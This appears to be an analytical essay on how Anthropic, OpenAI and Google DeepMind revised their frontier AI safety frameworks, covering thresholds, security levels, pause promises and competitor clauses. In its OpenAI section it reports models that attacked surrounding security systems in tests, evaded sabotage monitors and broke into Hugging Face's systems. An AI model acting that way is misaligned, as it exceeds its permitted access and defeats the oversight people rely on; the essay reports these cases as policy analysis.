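In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its scaling policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. For each capability threshold, the new version lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic uses the recommendations as a guide but makes no unconditional promise to follow them.

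The columns differ most at the threshold where AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The industry recommendation in version 3.4 calls for a strong argument that theft of the weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if the thieves are backed by a leading state. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4 security. In its own column, the company promises ambitious security research projects, thorough records of its AI development that AI systems would search for signs of trouble, and better testing of its models and safeguards, but it does not promise any particular security level.

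The industry column is also puzzling, because RAND defines SL4 as enough to withstand leading states' routine operations but not their top priorities. An agency that wanted these weights would surely make them a top priority. Anthropic partly addresses this by excluding attackers bound by a credible safety regime, since a developer would not need to treat them as threats, but a powerful state outside the regime would still be a problem. Even the company's idea of what would be sufficient may have come down somewhat, but ASL-4 was too vague for anyone to measure any change.

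Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. The total risk from AI depends on many developers, and if a careful one stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The company's tests had left it unsure whether it had crossed a threshold, so it had little evidence to show other companies and governments. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and the higher requirements looked very hard for one company to meet alone. Karnofsky gives less weight to the political disappointment, which he doesn't regard as new, and says his main reason for the rewrite was to correct design flaws.

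None of these reasons is evidence that weaker security would be enough. Anthropic acknowledges this by still publishing the stronger measures as its view of what would keep the risk low. The change from obligation to recommendation is drift by the definition used here, and Anthropic has been unusually open about it.

The saving was very large if the alternative was a pause of several years. Karnofsky says he wanted to make the change well before the last possible moment, which he thought might come fairly soon. It did come soon. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, and did not think its current models had reached the threshold.

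Under the old policy as Karnofsky describes it, Anthropic would have had to secure its model weights against states or stop once it reached that kind of capability. The comparison is imperfect because the company has since reworded the threshold and might have reached a different judgment under the older wording. Still, Anthropic seems to have turned the requirement into a recommendation only about nine months before it would have applied.

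Anthropic also rejected an easier option, which counts in its favour. In the post announcing version 3.0, it considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Because it had never finished defining those levels, it could have filled them in with measures it knew it could manage and then reported full compliance. Critics would have had a much harder time showing that anything had changed. Instead, the company published a high standard that it does not promise to meet, which invites people to ask how far short it falls.

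### Security work since the change

Anthropic has done some work on the kind of protection SL5 would involve. In February 2026 it set a goal of starting ambitious security projects by April, and it started two. In one, it tested what its ordinary work would be like under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few limited connections to the outside.

Anthropic was due to finish the first phase of this project, an inventory of what it would need and what that would cost, by May 15. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30 so that people could work on a broader programme of security improvements. It added that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

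By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running work in them to find out how much productivity it would lose. It had finished the inventory and begun using some of the controls. It planned to put some models into actual use in isolated environments soon, but had done little on the physical security those environments would need. Anthropic does not claim to have reached SL4 or SL5.

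The other project deals with sabotage, since an intruder who could not steal a model might alter or replace it. Anthropic built a system that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. It now signs all such internal traffic, and the system has so far caught one harmless glitch.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for the delay in May and had completed most of the work by the new deadline, so the delay may not have been just another convenient revision, even though it came ten days before the original deadline. Karnofsky offers some support for the change of priorities. He thinks the focus on model weights under ASL-3 may have led the company to neglect duller parts of security, and he isn't sure that protecting weights is the best use of a security team's time. Guarding the weights well doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting an unpatched server elsewhere. If he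 is right, a requirement written in 2023 around the theft of weights was aimed at slightly the wrong thing, and some of its loosening was a correction.

The timing is still uncomfortable. Anthropic wrote in its October plan that AI might automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to accomplish most of its current goals by then. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a broad programme of security improvements by July 1, 2027. Three weeks after publishing the plan, it announced that it had met the threshold.

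### The dispute over the pause

Most of the anger about version 3.0 concerned the promise to stop. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the old text already provided for the case where rivals did not make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That impression was close to a plain reading of the text, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

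The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. He observed that the company promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, then decides for itself whether the argument is good. One LessWrong commenter was sadder about what they saw as Karnofsky treating the lack of regulation as a fact about the world, when Anthropic had some responsibility for changing it.

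Karnofsky's main reply is that the promise was not worth much. He does not believe any leading AI company would stop unilaterally for long because of such a policy. If a company had made the promise for show, it would abandon it as soon as it became expensive, and people would then take all such policies less seriously. A company that meant it would spend its time worrying about a commitment that made no sense. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, similarly concluded that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to maintain commitments it will not follow.

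Whether Anthropic was right to remove its promise to pause depends on how likely it was to keep it. If there was no chance, the old text was misleading and the company was right to remove it. But even a one-in-five chance of a pause at a dangerous moment could be worth a great deal, and a company that broke the promise would have had to go back on its written word in public and under pressure. Karnofsky's confidence that the promise was never realistic comes from knowing the company well. Outsiders have to take that judgment on trust from the people who would find the promise most inconvenient.

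Karnofsky also argues, independently of this, that a lone pause would often do harm even if the company went through with it. Some competitors are not far behind and would see an opportunity. The evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous, so the public would see a company raising the alarm about a danger it could not demonstrate. Karnofsky compares the situation to a contest in which the player who is ahead makes the most credible offer of a draw. A company that has stopped competing has less to offer. He thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances, but he does not trust himself to describe them in advance.

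Critics can reply that competitors and governments also draw conclusions from a company that describes a catastrophic danger and carries on. Karnofsky thinks regulators might decide that the industry's talk about safety is empty, since companies do not plan to do what they say is necessary, or that they cannot leave safety to companies. He considers both conclusions largely true and sees no point in hiding them. His position is honest, but it gives up on one of the hopes of 2023, that legislators would take a demanding standard more seriously because a company had bound itself to it.

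Anthropic could have kept the promise until it was about to apply, in case better security turned up. Karnofsky says that the old requirements were distorting the company's work every day. He also thought that a last-minute change would teach other companies that they could scrap a safety commitment whenever it became inconvenient. This is a fair defence of the timing, but it would be more persuasive if the change had come a few years before the promise applied instead of a few months.

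By the end of 2026 there was a little evidence of how the company behaves without the promise. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Johnson (2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), the pause would last six weeks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to extend it if he was not satisfied with the progress by January. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

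The six-week delay is evidence against the expectation that Anthropic would never delay a model once it was free to continue. Six weeks is a real setback for a company in close competition. But the delay applies to releasing models and does not require the company to stop training them. It is also far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought state-proof security might take. The old policy would have made the company wait until it met a standard, whereas it now waits until its chief executive is satisfied.

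## How the pressure moves to judging whether the capability has arrived

A company that has promised safeguards for dangerous models can also avoid the obligation by concluding that its models are not dangerous yet. The temptation is greatest when the company cannot meet the safeguards and is unwilling to weaken them. Anthropic was in roughly this position with ASL-4 in 2025, the year before it rewrote the policy. The people judging whether a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds were therefore also deciding whether the company would have to stop.

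Karnofsky, who was advising Anthropic on these questions, says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", along with pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He writes that announcing a model had crossed a higher threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

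Both parts of this account suit him, since the pressure is an argument for the rewrite he led and the absence of bad calls protects the company's record. People under this kind of pressure also can't easily judge whether it affected them. But companies rarely admit that they had a strong reason to reach a particular answer in their own safety tests, and the admission makes it worth examining how much those tests left to judgment.

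### Biological weapons and the zone of ambiguity

The pressure would matter little if a test could show whether the capability had arrived, but no test has done so for biological weapons. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick question-and-answer tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity".

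*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested in a laboratory whether AI helps novices complete a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. The trial randomly assigned 153 participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, which amounts to four or five people in each group. The difference was not statistically significant.

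With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and the results appeared the following February. By then, Anthropic was assessing the risks of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. A developer cannot learn much about whether its latest model helps beginners from a trial of last year's models. Also in February, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, more than nine months after activating ASL-3. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that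 a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

When the evidence is ambiguous, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, so doubt favoured caution. The rule worked in May 2025, when the company activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. But it had the safeguards ready by then. At the next level, the same rule would have turned an inconclusive test into a pause of perhaps several years, so anyone applying it would have had a strong reason to find the case for safety good enough.

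### How Anthropic changed its thresholds

A company can also change what counts as crossing a capability threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several such changes, not all of them alike.

Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically upgrade the safeguards. It explained that it had chosen the trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities, at the level first described, called for ASL-3 safeguards. This is the right kind of reason because it concerns the danger, but Anthropic cited no particular finding to support it.

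The same revision made testing more flexible. Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests, which it thought could miss new risks or be too cautious, and replaced them with the requirement for a positive case. It also removed a fixed sixfold safety buffer and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three, because it had found that the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. These are plausible improvements, but they replaced numbers with judgments, which are easier to sway toward a desired answer.

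In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher biological weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. By May 2026, the threshold instead covered models that can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop a novel weapon, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will look only at it. A model might greatly speed up a weapons programme without replacing its rarest expert, and that would not meet the newer threshold.

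Anthropic has changed the threshold for AI research most often.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams, in AI or other important fields |
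| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, with a revised test for deciding when AI research has reached it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same idea again, but AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress does not count |

Anthropic said the April changes were mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive. In July it wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

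### What it means to double the rate of progress

Under version 3.4, models can cross the AI research threshold in two ways. They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or overall AI progress could double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. Together these make a ninefold gain in what Anthropic calls effective scale:

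3 × 3 = 9

Two normal years would bring a ninefold gain followed by another ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting both into one year:

9 × 9 = 81

So the doubled rate is 81-fold a year, and not 18-fold, as somebody might guess from the word "double".

Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reaches a similar figure of 2.5 to 3 times the usual pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment described below.

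Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery follows the square root of their product. Tripling the pace with the same computing power would then take nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, but stresses how uncertain the estimate is.

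A company could therefore make its researchers much more productive without coming near the threshold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimated in July that coding tools alone had more than doubled the effective output of researchers at Anthropic. Kwa started from the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Others at METR disagreed with the estimate. Even if Kwa was right, a doubling is well short of the tenfold increase in Cotra's calculation.

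The July revision also covers the case where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose the easy ideas have run out, and a year of work without AI tools would now bring only a threefold gain. With the tools, the gain stays ninefold. AI has then made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, since two threefold years make a ninefold gain. Anthropic decided that this doubling should not count, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out the help from AI, and progress might never accelerate.

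That answer is reasonable if the danger is a runaway process, but less so if the danger is theft, which is the reason for much of the protection Anthropic recommends at this threshold. A government that stole the model would get the same help with its own research whether or not Anthropic's progress had sped up.

### The August judgment

Anthropic was having trouble ruling out a crossing well before the summer of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored close to the highest level that each of the company's tests of AI research ability could usefully measure. Heavy users reported a median twofold speedup. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, whose remarks wunan reposted on LessWrong, complained that Anthropic offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration, although he suspected that the users' estimates were too high.

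In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found this argument inadequate. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that came out after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

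The next report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after the latest change to the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", as Zinner quotes it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

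The private version was less definite, and an investor who read only the public version would not have learned how close the judgment was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

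METR had access to the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

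The August judgment was therefore defensible, but the public summary of it was less so. The estimate of 1.97 was below 2, but nobody could measure the acceleration precisely enough for the difference to be meaningful. The policy also allowed Anthropic to find the threshold met if it *expected* progress to double. Because the estimate was just below 2 and models were still improving, the company needed a reason to expect the acceleration to stop there.

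### How uncertain the measurement was

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

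METR's main public calculation used a score that combines many benchmarks. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic had also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which could make the later improvement look more dramatic.

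Including unreleased models also changed how the trend looked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in the spring and an otherwise steady trend. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in the system cards (the documents that accompany a release) for two of its models. The newest internal models raised the figure to about 1.9.

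The threshold also requires a plausible link to automated research. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part a year earlier. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI assistance.

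Cotra concluded from this that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But a careful person could also have chosen the comparison with other companies' models, got 1.4, and concluded that it had not. The policy doesn't specify which calculation to use. METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted before publication, so readers cannot check whether that evidence favoured one calculation. Anthropic said it withheld details that could help other developers speed up.

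### The filings and the November determination

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic described the same uncertainty to investors three times, and Zinner compares the versions. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

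The determination is a forecast, based on Anthropic's expectations and general pace rather than on the performance of any existing model. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both what the company observes and what it expects. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

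Allowing forecasts makes sense because benchmarks measure a model after researchers have finished the work that produced it, so a company that waits for the scores will always learn about an acceleration late. The company's admission on November 2 describes this problem, and suggests that a company can recognise a crossing late even when nobody wants a delay.

### Honest repair or delay

The rewording of the threshold can look like an honest attempt to clarify a hard concept. "Dramatic acceleration" is too vague to apply, and a company that takes its policy seriously has to define the phrase before it can tell whether its own models meet it. Anthropic explained the July change publicly and admitted it was struggling with the definition.

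It is also unclear whether the threshold rose overall. In a note to the 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that effective scale had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and set the threshold at two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold. The 81-fold figure in version 3.4 is much lower. But Anthropic offers that figure only as an example, and it now also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, so the actual threshold could be close to the old one.

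The case for delay rests mostly on the timing. Anthropic narrowed the definition one week before it was due to judge its models, and it cited an argument about what the threshold should mean rather than new evidence about the danger. Mowshowitz expects this of every leading developer. He thinks that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a model may be close to crossing a threshold. He would also like companies to honour a threshold even when they believe the crossing should not count, because it is easy to rationalise in the rush to release a model.

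The July change seems more likely to have been a repair than an excuse to avoid the threshold. By July, Anthropic had already removed the obligation to stop, so it had less reason to avoid crossing. Crossing would still have brought unwelcome attention and perhaps a mandatory outside review, but METR was reviewing these reports anyway. Four months later, the company declared the threshold met under the narrower definition, based on a forecast it could have withheld for longer. Even so, if Anthropic had followed Mowshowitz's rule and applied the July definition only to models it built after that date, nobody would have had to guess at its motives.

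The same reasoning makes the changes from before February 2026 harder to trust, because crossing a threshold could still have been very burdensome for the company then. The lower of the two 2025 thresholds for AI research covered the automation of entry-level work. The rewrite dropped it as a separate item only months after the company's tests for AI research had stopped giving clear answers.

### Whether removing the penalty made the finding easier

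Karnofsky argued in February that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest in its risk reports once it no longer faced excessive consequences for reaching certain conclusions. Nine months later, the company announced that it had met its most serious threshold. Under the old policy, as people inside the company understood it, the same announcement would have committed Anthropic to a pause in the middle of a share offering. That prospect would very likely have affected the decision about whether the threshold had been met, which depended on choosing among estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

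The announcement also apparently did not yet trigger the policy's modest requirement for outside review. That requirement applies to a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic found that it had met the threshold without finding that any existing model had.

The penalty had changed, but so had the evidence, which was stronger in November than in August because the newest internal models had continued the faster trend. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, and a flat denial would have looked odd beside it. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up its own development, so the finding supported his case for slowing the industry down. US law also makes companies liable to investors for leaving important risks out of the documents they file before selling shares. Anthropic may therefore, unusually,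 have had more to lose by not reporting a crossing than by reporting one.

Any of these could have been enough, and there is no comparable company that kept the automatic pause and faced the same evidence. Anthropic's silence under the old policy doesn't settle the question either, because its models were weaker then and may not have crossed the threshold. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the company's August and November forecasts, which would show whether its expectations had changed or only its willingness to announce them. But METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic did not allow it to share.

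## Clauses that lower the requirement when competitors do not meet it

A company can leave both its requirement and its test unchanged and still end up with weaker safeguards, if its policy allows it to follow less careful rivals down. A *competitor clause* is a provision that lets a company lower its safeguards when other developers do not match them. On the scale used earlier, where a safeguard of strength 90 would make the risk acceptably low, it could work like this:

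1. A company promises 90, but adds that it may go lower if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with much weaker protection.
2. A rival releases such a model with safeguards of 40.
3. The company cites the rival and cuts its own safeguards to 45.
4. Other companies with similar clauses point to the same rival and do likewise.

Nobody has broken a promise or edited a policy, so comparing versions of these companies' frameworks would show no change. The rival at 40 now effectively sets the standard for everyone, and a careful company that stays at 90 has no influence on it. If another serious developer appears at 20, the whole group can move down again.

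How easily a company can lower its requirement depends on the wording of the clause, especially what a rival must do before the company can use it and what the company must then admit.

### From emergency exit to ordinary condition

METR proposed a demanding version of this clause in 2023. It worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it advised companies to leave themselves some flexibility. A company could keep scaling if it believed that other developers' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". It would also have to say that the danger was immediate and that its own systems contributed to it, which few companies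 would do lightly.

Anthropic's first policy had an even narrower exception. Williams and Freund quote it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*: the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence, so a commercial rival with mediocre security would not have qualified.

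In the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protection. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it said it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The clause was in a footnote, but Williams and Freund point out that it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

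Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only in certain circumstances, which it sets out in an appendix to version 3.4. The two promises to delay apply to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
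|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Rivals are close, and all of them have strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, delaying as needed |
| Rivals are close, and at least one lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |
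| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

One careless competitor among five is enough to put Anthropic in the third row. A secretive competitor has the same effect, because Anthropic needs strong evidence that *all* its competitors are careful and concedes that it will often lack the information to know this. In the first row, the delay can last as long as Anthropic's lead but no longer.

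These distinctions began to matter in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. OpenAI was also training frontier models at the time, so Anthropic would have struggled to find "clear evidence" that nobody else would soon meet it.

The admission that METR wanted remains more intact than the obligation. Anthropic now commits to acknowledging in its risk reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its *marginal risk*, meaning what it adds to the risk from other developers' models, is low. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own marginal risk is low, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,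 a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

The first version of the clause required none of this, so the disclosure rules have become stricter. But Anthropic has to give the extra explanations only once it has concluded that the industry-wide risk is high, and a company that finds them awkward to give has a reason to conclude that the risk is not high.

Karnofsky, who worked on METR's proposal, would now tone down its language about immediate and unacceptable risk. A company whose tests were as inconclusive as Anthropic's could not honestly make the statement METR had in mind.

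### OpenAI's marginal risk clause

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework that December and called it a "living document". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), added a section headed "Marginal risk". It applies when another developer releases or develops a model at one of OpenAI's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has occurred, it may lower its own safeguards in that area on three conditions:

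- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

This clause is safer than Anthropic's second version because it applies only after a rival has acted. When a forecast is enough, two companies can both lower their safeguards because each expects the other to go ahead, even though neither would have moved first.

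However, these conditions are less protective than they look. The first becomes easier to meet the more the rival's model helps attackers, because that leaves less for another model to add. The third only requires safeguards stronger than the rival's, so in the example above a safeguard of 41 would be enough. The section also doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old level if the rival improves. Finally, METR wanted a company to admit publicly that it was no longer developing AI safely, whereas OpenAI would publicly announce that its change made no meaningful difference.

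OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that other developers apply. This may matter more than the clause, because a rival's poor safeguards could lower what OpenAI regards as sufficient for an ordinary release without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment.

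It is less clear whether the rest of the 2025 revision lowered the requirement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". The revision replaced that limit with a promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents as a stronger requirement. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had measured the risk after safeguards, so a powerful model with good enough protection could have passed under either version. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and the treatment of misaligned models inside the company much better, but objected that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

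OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It moved nuclear weapons to a lower category, partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting, which makes the danger hard to measure but does not show that it is small.

### The first model at the Critical level

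OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at its higher level, Critical, until it had specified safeguards that would meet that standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

The update had not come by August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

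Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored. It restarted a large run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. The company released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

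Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying a standard. It wrote down much stricter controls within a few weeks, and the framework did not require it to publish them first or get anyone else's approval. But it never stopped all development of the model, and it wrote the standard while the model was waiting for release, which is the situation an advance requirement is supposed to prevent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September it was still working on how to codify its new practices.

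OpenAI did have new evidence about the model. In a set of attempts to jailbreak it for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, the predecessor tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over what its written reasoning revealed, and that when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors, which were one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on.

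None of these announcements mentioned a competitor's weaker safeguards, so OpenAI did not publicly use its marginal risk clause the first time it might have been convenient. But the framework does not fully explain the delay. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused the training partly to prevent another break-in.

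### Google DeepMind's recommendations

Google DeepMind adopted a version of Anthropic's two columns a year before Anthropic did. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, it presented itself as a leader that would put safeguards in place and hope others followed. The February 2025 version described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

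Google DeepMind recommends protection equivalent to RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for a model that could help poorly resourced people make a biological weapon, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The company does not commit to reaching SL4 alone. It reasons that such security protects society only if most developers adopt it, because a thief who fails at one company can try another.

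Google DeepMind's condition is open-ended. The company does not specify how many others must adopt similar measures, or commit to announcing that too few have done so. OpenAI, by contrast, has to confirm that a particular rival has acted and then announce its own response.

The companies also differ in what they say about capabilities they have not reached. Anthropic now considers a list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. OpenAI did not specify the Critical safeguards, but its default was to stop until someone did. Google DeepMind is the most specific of the three because it names security levels in advance, but it makes the weakest commitment, saying only that it might pause development or deployment if it could not protect a model adequately.

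### How general the loosening is

The main changes so far, apart from the revisions to Anthropic's thresholds and security standards covered earlier, divide as follows.

| Company and date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lets any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards trigger the competitor clause | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Makes its own adoption of safeguards depend partly on other developers | Looser |
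| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adds a section on models that deliberately undermine human control | Stricter |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adds the marginal risk clause | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stops tracking persuasion | Looser |
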